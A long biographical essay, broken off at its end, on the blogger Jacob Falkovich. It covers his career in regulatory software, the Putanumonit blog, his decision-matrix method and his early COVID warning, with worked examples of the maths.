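# Jacob Falkovich, author of Putanumonit: his career from rationalist blogging to tpot and an AI lab

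## His background, education and jobs, in his own account

Jacob Falkovich, known on Twitter as @yashkaf, is an essayist who started the blog Putanumonit in New York in October 2015. He helped run the city's LessWrong meetup, later joined the postrationalist scene on Twitter, and by May 2026 was a staff writer at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. For most of the time in between, he worked full-time in financial software, a job his readers knew little about.

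Falkovich learned rationality on LessWrong, he recalled in *Rationality Education and Dating* (2021), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, founded the web forum in 2009. Much of the material came from psychologists' work on biases such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong and related blogs. Its members try to reason and decide better, and many worry about AI risk. Postrationalists, or postrats, are people shaped by that community who find its approach too narrow and give more weight to intuition, social life or spiritual practice. Tpot, short for "this part of Twitter", is a loose network of accounts that grew partly out of postrationalist Twitter.

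In outline, his career runs as follows.

| When | What he did |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Completed a BSc in mathematics and physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem |
| Before 2011 | Traded interest-rate derivatives at a hedge fund |
| 2011–2013 | Studied for an MBA at Kenan-Flagler, the business school of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill |
| 2013–August 2024 | Worked in New York for AxiomSL, which became part of Adenza and then of Nasdaq |
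| October 2015 | Started Putanumonit |
| 2017 | Took a short sabbatical from AxiomSL |
| From 2018 | Built and managed products at AxiomSL |
| Late 2024 | Launched Second Person, a newsletter about dating |
| June 2025 | Advertised for a new job on Putanumonit |
| By September 2025 | Found one |

Most of these dates come from *Jacob Will Work for You* (2025), the post in which Falkovich asked readers to help him find that job. He called it his "hire-me doc", so he had reason to make the story attractive, but he included several failures. Its dates also agree with what he had said when no job was at stake. In his September 2020 conversation with Greenberg, he gave the same year, 2011, for coming to the United States to study.

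The outside sources confirm details about Falkovich's employer, but not what he did there. According to Nasdaq's *Legal Notices*, the exchange acquired Adenza in November 2023. *Nasdaq–Adenza*, in the trade publication WatersTechnology, describes Adenza as a combination of AxiomSL and another software firm, Calypso.

Two other pages on his blog, a short self-introduction and a page of answers to readers' questions, need more care. He dated neither, but a commenter on the second page suggested checking back in one year, on 23 July 2020, so at least that exchange is from July 2019. Falkovich promised the people asking questions complete honesty, but in the self-introduction he set a rule that if readers can't tell whether something is a joke, it is one. This hardly matters for a degree or a job title, because the later résumé gives names and years that fit. However, readers can't learn from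 these pages how good he was at his work or how closely he has lived by the principles he professes.

### Israel, a trading desk and business school

Falkovich told readers that he was born in "a huge, cold city" and grew up in "a small, warm country", which is Israel. He doesn't name the city in these accounts, but the biography that accompanies Greenberg's podcast describes him as Russian-Israeli, so a Russian city is the obvious guess. The biography also calls him "the only rationalist with an MBA", presumably as a joke, which is typical of how he and others write about him.

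Falkovich writes in his résumé that as a teenager he skipped a lot of school and finished in the top three of most national youth mathematics olympiads. He spent his compulsory military service on field research into electro-optical systems, which combine optics with electronics. He calls his undergraduate grades "just average" in the résumé, though in his earlier answers to readers he had described himself as slightly above average in his mathematics department and a long way from seriously considering an academic career.

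He went into finance instead, day-trading interest-rate derivatives, contracts whose value depends on interest rates. Six months in, he picked up *Fooled by Randomness* from the office shelf. The book, by the former trader Nassim Taleb, is about how easily people in markets mistake luck for skill. Falkovich concluded that nobody at the firm, himself included, had any edge over the market. He still liked finance, so he applied to business schools.

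Kenan-Flagler admitted him at 23 with ordinary grades and very little work experience, but a score of 770 out of 800 on the GMAT, the standard admission test, which put him in the top 0.5% of candidates. He found the classes easy after mathematics, worked as a teaching assistant for two professors in his second year, and sat in on doctoral courses in econometrics, the statistics that economists use. He found American office culture harder, and had to learn from scratch how to write a work email, how to network, and what "business casual" means in each industry.

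He interviewed for management consulting jobs in Atlanta, but his only offer was in New York, from AxiomSL, which then had about 50 people. Its chief financial officer liked his military service, and Falkovich liked that his future boss could explain in plain words how the team made money.

### Eleven years of regulatory software

Falkovich has described himself as working in banking regulation in 2015 and as a product manager at a financial software company some years later. Both descriptions refer to AxiomSL, and he never worked for a regulator.

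Banks must regularly send regulators standardised reports on what they own, what they owe and how much they could lose. When Falkovich joined AxiomSL in 2013, he recalls, it sold templates that arranged a bank's own calculations in the format the regulator required. The hard part was calculating the right ratios and totals from raw records of loans and trades, which banks usually paid consultants to do in spreadsheets. AxiomSL planned to win that work by automating it.

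In his first year Falkovich was the main developer of two such products. One computed banks' net exposure to foreign countries for a US report known as FFIEC 009. The other calculated risk-weighted assets under Basel III, the international capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The idea behind risk-weighting is simple enough. The rules assign each asset a weight according to how risky it is, and the bank adds up the weighted amounts:

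$$\text{RWA} = \sum_i w_i E_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the size of each exposure and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a bank holds $100 million each of US government bonds (weight 0%), sound home mortgages (50%) and ordinary company loans (100%). Its risk-weighted assets are $150 million, so it would need $12 million of its own capital to meet a minimum requirement of 8%. A real bank has an enormous number of positions, and most of the work is deciding which weight applies to each.

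Both products worked, but neither sold to more than a few clients. Falkovich partly blames himself, because he had put function ahead of ease of use. The banks also had their own expensive, unreliable ways of producing these numbers, and AxiomSL did not know how to persuade them to switch.

From 2014 to 2017 AxiomSL sent him to install its software on site at banks, among them Morgan Stanley, PNC and Silicon Valley Bank. He started the blog in those years, during a stalled client project that left him time to read. He concluded that the banks were not paying for creativity or initiative. Some wanted working software by a certain date, but they might also want reassurance that they were doing what their competitors did, someone to call in an emergency, or a scapegoat. At headquarters he helped with recruiting and wrote the company's first technical aptitude test for applicants. He calls judging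 talent the hardest thing he has tried, and cites a developer whom AxiomSL hired against his advice and who became one of his most competent collaborators.

During his 2017 sabbatical he learned Spanish in Latin America and interned at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. He had the success he is proudest of after returning to AxiomSL's product team.

The Single-Counterparty Credit Limits rule came out in the United States in August 2018. It limits how much a large bank could lose if any one borrower or trading partner fails, generally to 25% of the bank's core capital. To comply, a bank must find every loan, security and derivative that ties it to the same counterparty, treat related companies as one where the rule requires it, adjust for collateral, and compare the total with the limit. Software can do all of this once someone has translated the legal text into exact instructions.

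Falkovich estimates that this translation takes a large vendor about twelve months, as specialists read the rule, product managers write specifications, developers build the product, and marketers make brochures, each group waiting for the one before. He did it with one developer (the one he had advised against) and one rules analyst, all working at the same time. Ten weeks after publication, he showed a client a working demonstration. Of the 25 US banks subject to the rule, 14 eventually bought the product, which brought in several million dollars a year. These figures are his own, and no one else's account of the project is available to check them against.

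Falkovich described the same job more briefly in his answers to readers. He wrote that his team turned convoluted regulatory documents into software that mostly does "a bunch of SQL on big bank data" and sends the results to the authorities. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, for example to find every loan to a given company and add them up. He then went to persuade banks that the software was cheaper and more reliable than consultants. So a product manager of this kind decides what the software must do, explains it to the people who write the code, and helps sell it.

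Everything Falkovich worked on in his job used bank data, and he could write the code, so the description of him as a data and analytics professional, which people sometimes use, is half right. But his calculations followed formulas that regulators had already fixed. Data scientists mostly draw conclusions from data without a prescribed formula, and Falkovich did that largely outside his job. He studied econometrics as an extra at business school, and the side jobs he listed for readers included automating statistical analysis in JavaScript. In the self-introduction he called himself a "data science amateur", noting that "amateur" comes from the Latin for "to love". His rule about jokes might be a reason to discount this, but the description fits his employment history almost literally.

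The work got slower as the company grew. In 2021 he was managing a product for the Brazilian market with a team spread over four countries, passing requirements to developers in Ukraine and explaining the software to client managers in Latin America. That year the private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought AxiomSL and merged it into Adenza, which Nasdaq later acquired for $10.5 billion. Product management mostly moved away from New York, and Falkovich's team became "pre sales", spending its days on slide decks, demonstrations and conference talks. The product decisions he still made needed approval from more and more people. He told his boss in June 2024 that he wanted to leave, and left in August.

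He then wrote *Second Person*, which he described in the LessWrong series *Coupling for Decouplers* as a weekly newsletter of "dating philosophy". By June 2025 he was looking for work again. In a post that month, he presented himself as a generalist for teams whose problems change too fast for job descriptions, and suggested he might run operations at a research group, be a part-time finance chief for a start-up, or set product strategy at a growing financial technology firm. He said writing was not his first choice, because he found it lonely. On 27 August, Falkovich (2025) announced in *Second Person* a new job and the newsletter's last month. In mid-September he added a note to the June post saying he had found his "dream job", which was as a writer at Thinking Machines Lab.

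### Stated ethics and politics

A reader asked Falkovich to describe his worldview, including his ethics and politics. Falkovich replied that the entire blog was the answer, but also gave a short one. He wrote that the experience of conscious beings is what matters morally, which he holds as a personal intuition and doesn't claim is a fact about the universe. He thinks people's values are similar enough to make something like preference utilitarianism a sensible goal, where the best action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects. Day to day, he relies just as much on virtue ethics, which starts from what sort of person to be, and he gives radical honesty as an example.

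In politics he is more willing to endorse an explicit consequentialism that judges a policy by how much pleasure and suffering it produces. His example is multiplying American foreign aid by ten. This standard differs from the first, since people often want things that don't make them happier, and he didn't explain what he would do when the two conflict. He was replying in a comment thread, so it would be unfair to read this as a worked-out theory.

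He is also, in his words, "strongly biased to prefer individual liberty and choice". He would legalise drugs, sex work and markets in human organs, and abolish state-wide zoning. He argues that people's lives would go better than they do now if they had more freedom to experiment, succeed and fail. Some libertarians would defend the same policies with the non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone, including governments, to start using force against others, but Falkovich says he does not hold it sacred. Unlike an argument from absolute rights, his depends on how the policies affect people. If a legal organ market left its sellers worse off, he would have to count that against the policy, though it is unclear how much evidence it would take to overcome the bias he admits to.

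When Falkovich arrived in the United States in 2011, he kept getting drawn into debates about Israel, and he argued as an advocate. A couple of years later he read Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer", about how political argument turns people into soldiers for a side. He told Greenberg that he saw at once how simplistic it had been to view the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as good against evil, and he was embarrassed. He then began noticing the same habit in nearly everyone around him.

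Falkovich ranks what he calls "optimistic humanism" as the most important part of his outlook. He wrote that people are valuable and can go on making their lives better, and he has no patience with the idea that they should stop having children and give up prosperity as a penance. He attributes his optimism partly to luck and a resilient temperament, and partly to rationalist training, which worked on him like home-made cognitive-behavioural therapy. But when asked to name the biggest problem, he first gave the heat death of the universe, and then, as the biggest one anybody can do something about, human extinction within the next century. His reason was that our capacity to destroy ourselves is growing faster than our wisdom. He would bet on a 90% chance that humanity survives the century, though he added that emotionally he lives as if it were 98%.

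## Putanumonit from 2015 to 2026, as its archive shows it

The name Putanumonit is short for "put a number on it", and Falkovich also uses it as a verb. Estimates of humanity's chance of survival, given as percentages, are normal on the blog. In a 2026 post, he recalled that before starting it he spent a stalled client project reading LessWrong all day and dreaming of joining the bloggers.

He explained the idea in *We Hold These Truths* (2015), a month after starting. He argued that people often give terrible answers to questions that a simple calculation would settle, and that neither intelligence nor reading about biases protects them. He accepted that football players may weigh risk and reward differently from him, but said he would bet that many never think to compare the two. In his view, putting a number on a question forces the comparison and exposes mistakes. He added in a footnote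 that he doesn't compute the net present value of brushing his teeth (what the future benefits are worth today).

He expected to get things wrong in public. In his *User's Manual*, he promised a small payment to anyone who clearly explained a serious error. He also adopted Crocker's Rules, meaning he invited people to criticize him without the usual politeness.

Falkovich planned to practise quietly for a few years, until he could write something that deserved readers. But he recounted in *A Year of Putting a Numonit* (2016) that Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, linked to his third post and sent him 5,000 readers. In late December 2015 he set himself the goal of getting onto Alexander's blogroll, a list of recommended blogs, in 2016, and he was on it by 29 December. Putanumonit's subjects in its first year included EpiPens, drug regulation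 and whether one can put a number on God.

### Counting months and categories

As of July 2026, Putanumonit's WordPress archive showed at least one post in every month from October 2015 to November 2021, a run of 74 months. After that, fewer months had posts.

| Year | Months with at least one post |
|---|---|
| 2015 (from October) | 3 |
| 2016–2020 | 12 each year |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5 |
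| 2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2 |
| 2026 (to July) | 2 |

The list includes every month with a post of any kind. July 2019 is on it, although that month contains only an interview, a guest post about octopuses and a notice about where else readers could look. The two months listed for 2025 contain a notice about his dating newsletter and the job advertisement.

Falkovich published 32 posts in 2019, or one every eleven days, which fits his remark in October 2018 that he wrote on a cycle of 7 to 14 days. Twelve of the 32 were interviews, podcasts, guest posts, links or notices, so about 20 were his own pieces.

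Falkovich was still at AxiomSL when the gaps began in December 2021, and for most of 2024, when the blog had no posts, so a new job doesn't explain the slowdown. After he left, he had time to write again, but he spent it on *Second Person*.

He also sorts posts into categories, of which there were 28 by July 2026. The largest is rationality, with 29 posts, followed by love (25), meta (24, largely housekeeping), "something else" (23), life (20), policy and economics (19) and money (15). Artificial intelligence has 2. The counts add up to 295, but this includes some posts more than once because they belong to several categories. The 40 posts from late September 2018 to the end of 2019 have 50 category labels in total. If that ratio holds throughout, he has published roughly 240 posts.

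The labels describe subjects, so they are a poor guide to how much calculation the blog contains. "Math class" and "model agency" (apparently a pun on mathematical models) together have only 27 posts, but he also put numbers on love, sport and shopping. Some labels are misleading. "Alignment" usually means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, but one of the two posts with that label is a 2018 philosophy essay about distinguishing properties of reality from properties of minds. "Hedgehog alert" marks controversial essays, for which he was saving photographs of his pet hedgehog.

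The archive has no category for covid, although Falkovich told Greenberg in 2020 that his most-read post was one from that February urging readers to prepare for it. The counts also leave out everything he published elsewhere, including his series for the group blog Ribbonfarm and all of *Second Person*, so the 25 posts on dating greatly understate his interest in the subject.

### WordPress, Substack and secondperson.dating

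Putanumonit was on WordPress.com in July 2026, when its newest post was dated 2 June, and it was still there in September. People often say, incorrectly, that it moved to the newsletter platform Substack.

Falkovich moved his writing about dating to a separate site. On 6 January 2025 he told the blog's readers that he was writing "The Dating Sequences" at secondperson.dating. The title alludes to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning. The site, *Second Person*, runs on Substack, as Falkovich mentions in *Coupling for Decouplers*. Some of its posts were for paying subscribers only. He had first planned a book, and wrote a proposal before scrapping it. In the same account he calls Putanumonit "my old rationalist blog" and mentions no Substack edition of it. When he announced the end of *Second Person*, he said a book was taking shape after all.

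### How the decision matrix works

The method that got Falkovich into the press is the decision matrix, a table that scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the results. The total for option $j$ is

$$S_j = \sum_i w_i s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. This is the same kind of sum as the risk-weighted assets he calculated for banks, except that regulators set the banks' weights and here the person choosing has to supply them.

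Suppose someone is deciding between two jobs and scores each out of 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Interest | 0.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Commute | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.4** | **6.8** |

Job B wins. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, job A wins instead, by 7.0 to 6.5. If interest and commute keep their original 3:2 ratio, job A wins once pay has more than about 58% of the weight.

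Falkovich's guide to the method, *Goddess Spreadsheet* (2017), takes its title from the Greek myth in which Paris must choose between three goddesses. Each offers him a bribe, and he accepts Aphrodite's offer of the beautiful Helen, which leads to the Trojan War. Falkovich argues that Paris's mistake was considering only one variable.

Much of the guide is about avoiding self-deception. Falkovich warns that people who have already made a gut decision shouldn't bother scoring their options, because "the numbers will magically come out to support the decision" and a pretty spreadsheet will make it harder to reconsider. This is a sizeable concession, since he had written in 2015 that numbers make people less biased. He says anyone still undecided should choose in advance whether to take the top-scoring option, take it only if the gap is large, or just rule out the weakest options.

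To find the criteria, he borrows "goal factoring" from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. The chooser lists everything they want from something, imagines getting exactly that and nothing else, and asks whether they would be content. Someone who thinks a car is only for getting to work would picture a cardboard box that costs $2,000 a year and teleports them there after they sit in it for 30 minutes. If the box would disappoint them, the list is missing something, and Falkovich says what other people will think is almost always part of it.

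Each score needs reference points from outside the options. In his matrix for choosing a pet, a snail gets 1 out of 5 for cuddliness, a short-haired dog 3 and the fluffiest rabbit 5, which makes it easy to give a hedgehog 2. He tells readers to score every option on one criterion before moving to the next, to avoid the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises each separate score. After the arithmetic, they should check whether anything in the totals surprises them.

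### Do the weights decide the answer?

They plainly do in the job example. *Multi-Factor Decision Making Math*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible), raises a more radical objection. It compares adding weighted factors to adding seconds to grams. The sum needs a conversion rate, such as three seconds to two grams, and no rate is better than any other.

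Falkovich's guide contains a reply to that discussion, though the discussion wasn't about him. In his approach, a weight should measure a definite step, such as $1,000 off the price of a car against one second off its time to reach 60 miles an hour, rather than how important price or speed is in the abstract. People can judge such trades because they make them whenever they shop.

For readers who want to be rigorous, Falkovich describes a method that companies use to set prices. The person choosing a car invents a set of cars, each good in some ways and bad in others, and compares them two at a time until they form a ranking. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ranking. If a second of acceleration gets twice the weight of $1,000, it is worth $2,000 to that person. He tells readers who don't want to do this to make up the weights, because he thinks a guess is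 better than no number at all.

The reply works if the person's preferences are consistent. No law of physics sets an exchange rate between seconds and dollars, but a particular buyer can still have one. Muddled comparisons also produce weights, though, and the totals look just as precise. It therefore makes sense to check, as with the two jobs, how far the weights must move before the winner changes. If a small change is enough, the chooser at least knows which question they still need to think about.

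Readers raised more technical problems in the comments. One, who was looking for a place to live, worried that a price of $500 with a weight of 5 would add 2,500 points and swamp every factor scored from 1 to 5. The guide's rule about definite steps solves this. If $100 matters as much as one point on a scale with a weight of 5, each dollar should have a weight of 0.05, so $500 counts for 25 points.

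Another reader asked about qualities, such as acceleration, that stop mattering beyond a certain level. Falkovich suggested converting them into a desirability score and said the problem would rarely change the result. A third reader proposed scoring each quality $x$ above or below zero and adding up $e^x - e^{-x}$. Under that formula, a single score of −3 outweighs eight scores of +1, which would suit someone who thinks one terrible flaw should rule out an option.

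Falkovich didn't follow all his own advice. In the 2015 personal decision he uses as an example, he divided 100 points among his criteria without fixing a rule in advance. He gave one category 27 points, though he thought it deserved 50, because he had little information about it. This is defensible because an unreliable score should count for less, but it means his weights mix how much he valued each category with how well he could measure it. The result surprised him, which suggests he hadn't rigged it. He still found it hard to say how much the matrix had affected his choice.

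### The Economist and The New York Times

Falkovich's podcast biography calls him famous for bringing decision matrices to the pages of both publications, but journalists wrote the articles about him. One was a cover story in *1843*, The Economist's culture magazine. In *Paper of Record* (2020), Falkovich called the idea of using the matrix outside the office "not remotely original to me", and seemed amused that it was enough to make him known.

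Kim Velsey's New York Times article, which Boston.com reran as *What's the best way to pick an apartment?* (2020), describes a real matrix from start to finish. Falkovich's household had to move at short notice and drew up 22 criteria, giving size a weight of 10, a lift 4 and laundry 1. For location, they used the average length of ten weekly commutes. Falkovich told Velsey that without weights, people refuse to live without a dishwasher, when they should ask whether having one is worth $100 or $200 a month to them.

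They saw more than 20 apartments, sometimes separately, and used the matrix to see how the other had rated each place. It also gave them the confidence to walk away from a crowded open house that had made them competitive. The apartment they were leaving scored 209, and the other listings scored between 180 and 215. Then a duplex in Brooklyn scored 238, and they begged the broker to cancel the next viewing. Falkovich called this "two deviations up", but the gap was if anything larger, because the other listings' scores were so close together.

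But the duplex's winning score may have been too high. The couple understood that it had 1,400 square feet, but later suspected that this included a rickety terrace they weren't allowed to use. Size had a weight of 10, so an error there mattered a lot. Anyone who picks the highest of 20 scores runs this risk, because an option can come first by being better or through errors in its favour. The couple remained happy with the apartment. Falkovich told people who thought he was outsourcing his heart to a spreadsheet that "my heart is confused" and needed some structure.

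Alice Hines's *1843* article was about his use of spreadsheets in dating. He meant to refuse her until he read her earlier work and found it unusually free of ideology. One of his readers complained that Hines had presented matrices as a way of arranging relationships on women's terms. Falkovich replied that she described people without preaching about them. He read the article as a story about family-oriented capitalists like himself, who had learned about matrices in business school and were taking up something that began among queer radicals. Neither of them discussed whether matrices lead to better choices.

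### When to stop looking, and what to do with money

In *Exponential Secretary* (2019), Falkovich considered how to choose among options that arrive one at a time, whereas a matrix compares options that are all available at once. In the classic secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37%, then take the first who is better than all of those. This succeeds about 37% of the time.

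Falkovich objects that the rule uses only rankings, when in real life people usually have scores as well. Interviewers grade candidates, and drivers can see the price at each petrol station. He illustrates this with the scores he gave in retrospect to his first 20 dates in New York, which begin 4.9, 6.2, 5.8, 8.1, 4.8, 6.5. With 20 candidates, the standard rule rejects the first seven, including the 8.1, and then accepts only a higher score, which may never come. The scores show that the 8.1 is exceptional, since the other five of these six average 5.6.

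The mathematics supports him if the searcher knows how scores are distributed. The best policy is then to accept any score higher than the expected result of continuing. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last candidate is worth 0.5 on average, so the one before needs to beat only 0.5. With two candidates still to come, the threshold is 0.625, because half the time the next one will beat 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and otherwise the searcher takes the last one, worth 0.5 on average.

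This policy aims for the highest average score, which is closer to what most people want than the best chance of finding the single top candidate. In practice, people must estimate the spread from the candidates they have already met, and a score given in retrospect reflects information nobody has on a first date.

In his essays on money, he applies the same habit to spending and saving. "Shopping for Happiness", which heads the blog's list of its best posts, puts purchases on a single scale so readers can compare how much happiness their dollars buy. In "Buying Value, Not Price" (April 2019), he argues that a purchase's overall value often has little to do with its cost. "Get Rich Real Slowly" (June 2019) covers low-risk ways to save and "how much of a scam each one is". He includes index funds among them, although a fund that tracks the stock market can lose more than a third of its value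 in a bad year.

"In Defense of Finance" (December 2018) drew 55 comments, the most among those 40 posts from 2018 and 2019. In his summary on Putanumonit, Falkovich wrote that the less people know of the basic facts about the financial industry, the more they hate it and the surer they feel that they can fix it. Because of his job, he knew more of those facts than most critics, but he also had a reason to think well of the industry. Even if its critics are ignorant, that doesn't prove the industry works well. Eighteen days later he published a follow-up on how finance improves and "why it sometimes sucks".

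## From the New York rationalist meetup to tpot

On his LessWrong profile, Falkovich writes that he "helps run the New York LW meetup". The line is undated, and he doesn't say when he started or how much of the organising he did. He can't have founded the group, because it already existed in about 2011, when he was starting business school in North Carolina and hadn't yet discovered LessWrong. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an anonymous essay, quotes a letter that Yudkowsky wrote to the New York chapter after visiting it around that time.

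In *The Treacherous Path to Rationality* (2020), Falkovich compares the rationalist community to a martial arts dojo. People who start reasoning things out mostly fail at first, and others often sneer at them for trying, so they need somewhere that encourages them. He accepts that the community undervalues tact and intuition, but thinks beginners need the push to reason things out. He had seen many people leave. He thought some were uneasy where wealth, looks and social grace earn little respect, and that talk of AI killing everyone or of freezing brains put others off.

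### Does rationality improve people's lives?

Falkovich argued that rationalist self-improvement works in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, published in December 2019. He imagines a world that has forgotten people can train at basketball. Experts explain why some players shoot better than others and tell everyone else that missing is human nature, until a few amateurs start practising and improve. The experts stand for psychologists like Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases but doubted that people could learn to overcome them. The comparison makes rationality seem a little easier to train than it is, because a basketball player sees at once whether the ball went in, but someone who changes career never finds out how the old one would have gone.

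Scott Alexander, himself part of the community, made the most serious objection, which is that rationalists don't seem unusually successful. He told Falkovich that anyone so intelligent and motivated would have done equally well with some other self-improvement philosophy. One of his test cases was Bitcoin, which LessWrong users were discussing in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F on this test. In a survey of his readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% over $100,000.

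Falkovich gave both the community and himself an A. He pointed out that two thirds of those readers were under 30, and that many had arrived too late or had no money to risk. He estimated that at most 1% of Americans had made $1,000 this way. But the average American is a poor comparison for young people who spend their time on technical blogs. Other young people with similar interests would be a better one, and he gives no figures for them.

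He also examined Alexander's guess that the correlation between rationality and success is closer to 0.1 than to 1. When one variable is simply whether someone belongs to a group, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the average incomes inside and outside the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of everyone's income, and $p$ is the share of people in the group. A few very high earners make $s$ enormous, so even a large difference between the averages gives a tiny $r$. In the survey, the correlation between coming from LessWrong and income was −0.01. When Falkovich raised every rationalist's income by 25% in the data, the correlation rose only to 0.02, and he would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1.

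So the survey could easily miss a benefit well worth having. But its results would look much the same if there were no benefit, and Falkovich's positive evidence comes largely from his own life. His finances, friendships and state of mind improved greatly at about the time he discovered LessWrong, which he dates to around 2013, when he also finished business school and started work in New York.

He didn't expect quick improvement. Someone who gets 3% better each year will be about 27% better after eight years and three times better after 37, so a student who starts at 18 would notice a great difference by 55. He also thought most readers never really try. Only 7% of respondents to LessWrong's latest survey had attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop.

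In a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, he conceded that efficient markets should stop rationalists from being ten times better at starting companies, because competitors would already be using any easy way to make money. But he argued that few people have a strong incentive to help anyone else find a good relationship, and that even dating apps make money from customers who stay single. Simple improvements might therefore still be available in private life, such as learning how other people communicate or setting a five-minute timer to make a plan.

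Falkovich also thinks rationality protects people from manipulation. In his view, a few clever and ruthless people design outrage media, predatory financial products and expensive status symbols to exploit everyone else's biases. He wrote that rationality keeps him "away from outrage and in index funds", though it doesn't help him design a better scam.

I find this more plausible than the claim about income, but it is harder to test, since nobody keeps good records of scams avoided or relationships improved. It also doesn't explain Bitcoin, because Bitcoin trades in a market. To explain Bitcoin, he argues that the world is getting stranger faster than tradition can keep up, so the rewards for thinking independently are growing.

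### "Seeing the Smoke" and the pandemic

On 27 February 2020, Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke*, named after a psychology experiment from the 1960s. In the experiment, people sitting alone in a room that filled with smoke soon left, but almost everyone stayed when two other people in the room seemed unconcerned. Falkovich thought most people were treating COVID-19 the same way. He joked that the worst thing that could happen to them was to be seen preparing "before you're given permission to", and he gave his readers permission to prepare.

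He blamed poor intuition about exponential growth as well as social pressure. If a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47 but only a sixteenth on day 44, when it is still easy to ignore. He wrote that cases outside China were doubling every five days. At that rate, they would multiply by 64 in a month and by about 4,000 in two. One reader objected that Ebola had also grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off.

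Falkovich told readers to learn the symptoms, stock up on food, soap and medicine, and decide in advance what would make them change their routines. He estimated that a month's supply of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost $100. He had stocked up for a month himself and put off booking flights for April.

He had also sold 10% of his shares, a bigger step for someone who believed in efficient markets and hadn't made an active trade in a decade. On 17 February Yudkowsky had asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who replied thought prices should be falling, but trusted the market over their own judgement. Falkovich stared at the tweet for a long time, then sold. American shares then lost about a third of their value by late March. If he had bought back at the bottom, he would have saved about 3% of his holdings. One good trade is also weak evidence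 of skill.

Within days, Alexander recommended the essay in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), sending readers to Falkovich for reasons they might want to prepare and to other writers for advice on how to do it. Falkovich had also posted the essay on LessWrong, where the moderators featured it and readers later voted it among the best posts of 2020. A reader in Australia wrote that it was the first thing to make them take the virus seriously.

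Others thought he was encouraging panic. One LessWrong commenter argued that the reaction to the virus would do more harm than the virus, and another wanted people to have less permission to panic. Falkovich answered that businesses can cope with 2% of their staff off sick, but not with 20% ill and the rest in quarantine.

A later reviewer on LessWrong, DirectedEvolution, checked how early the warning was by going through the New York Times's coverage that February. The paper had reported on 2 February that the outbreak looked increasingly like a pandemic, and by the week of Falkovich's essay many articles were warning of one. DirectedEvolution concluded that Falkovich was roughly in step with the paper, though he went further in telling readers to act. The reviewer was more impressed by the share sale, which came before most of the crash.

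Falkovich credited rationality with teaching him to see the smoke, but one of his readers offered the simpler explanation that rationalists had each other. In conformity experiments, people resist the crowd much more easily if even one other person agrees with them. Falkovich's own account fits this quite well. He told Greenberg that an acquaintance who lived alone had warned him on 10 February, while buying food and ammunition. Falkovich said he took another two weeks to write about it because he was more sociable and cared more about what people thought.

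### Why most people don't reason this way

The essay brought Falkovich about 500 new Twitter followers. From June 2020 he saw friends and gave small parties in Brooklyn, because he had calculated that few people there were infected. Some of the new followers, who had admired his caution, told him that such hubris was sure to give him COVID. He replied that the disease comes from a virus, not from offending the gods.

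He used the story to argue with Greenberg about how to teach rationality. Greenberg's organisation produces decision-making tools and lessons on particular biases. Falkovich thought these assumed a reader who already wanted to think more clearly, and that "basically no people" are in that situation. Most people took their views on masks from their political side, and he expected them to use any lesson about biases to argue against their opponents. He wanted to find the few who might be willing to change, and to prepare them emotionally for how hard it would be.

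Greenberg agreed that social pressure was strong. In late February he had urged people to consider preparing, and two of them emailed to attack him for it. But he pointed out that a group often tells its members what to care about without telling them what to do about it. Someone whose friends expect them to worry about climate change can still compare ways of reducing it, as long as the friends have no fixed opinion on those. Falkovich answered with nuclear power, which he thinks many environmentalists reject for aesthetic reasons. Greenberg replied that the group did have an opinion on nuclear power, so the example didn't refute him.

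A few weeks after that conversation, Falkovich set out his side in *The Treacherous Path*. He distinguishes explicit reason, which means gathering data, calculating and checking for bias, from intuition and from social cognition, the habit of believing whatever helps a person fit in. Intuition and social cognition usually work well enough. Intuition is good at anything people have practised or evolved to do, and copying others is a fine way to learn to cook. Explicit reason did better on COVID because the problem was new, with plenty of data and little trustworthy analysis.

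That makes his conclusion much less hopeful than the one he reached ten months earlier. A beginner gets little reward at first, and may then overdo it by trying to justify every friendship and decision with an argument. He gives the example of a young woman who contacted him in June 2020 to learn about rationality. Three months later she stopped seeing him and other rationalists because ideas she had picked up from them, which he had thought harmless, were causing her serious distress. One was that people differ in intelligence in ways that are hard to change.

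The early warnings also attracted the New York Times. Falkovich recalls that its reporter Cade Metz interviewed him and other rationalists in 2020, mostly about how they had recognized the COVID threat early. He told Metz that "people can use explicit reason to figure things out, but they rarely do". The story's focus then shifted to Alexander, and Falkovich accused Metz of threatening to reveal Alexander's identity. In a later LessWrong comment, Falkovich wrote that talking to Metz was frustrating and pointless, but not dangerous.

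### A postrationalist from 2019?

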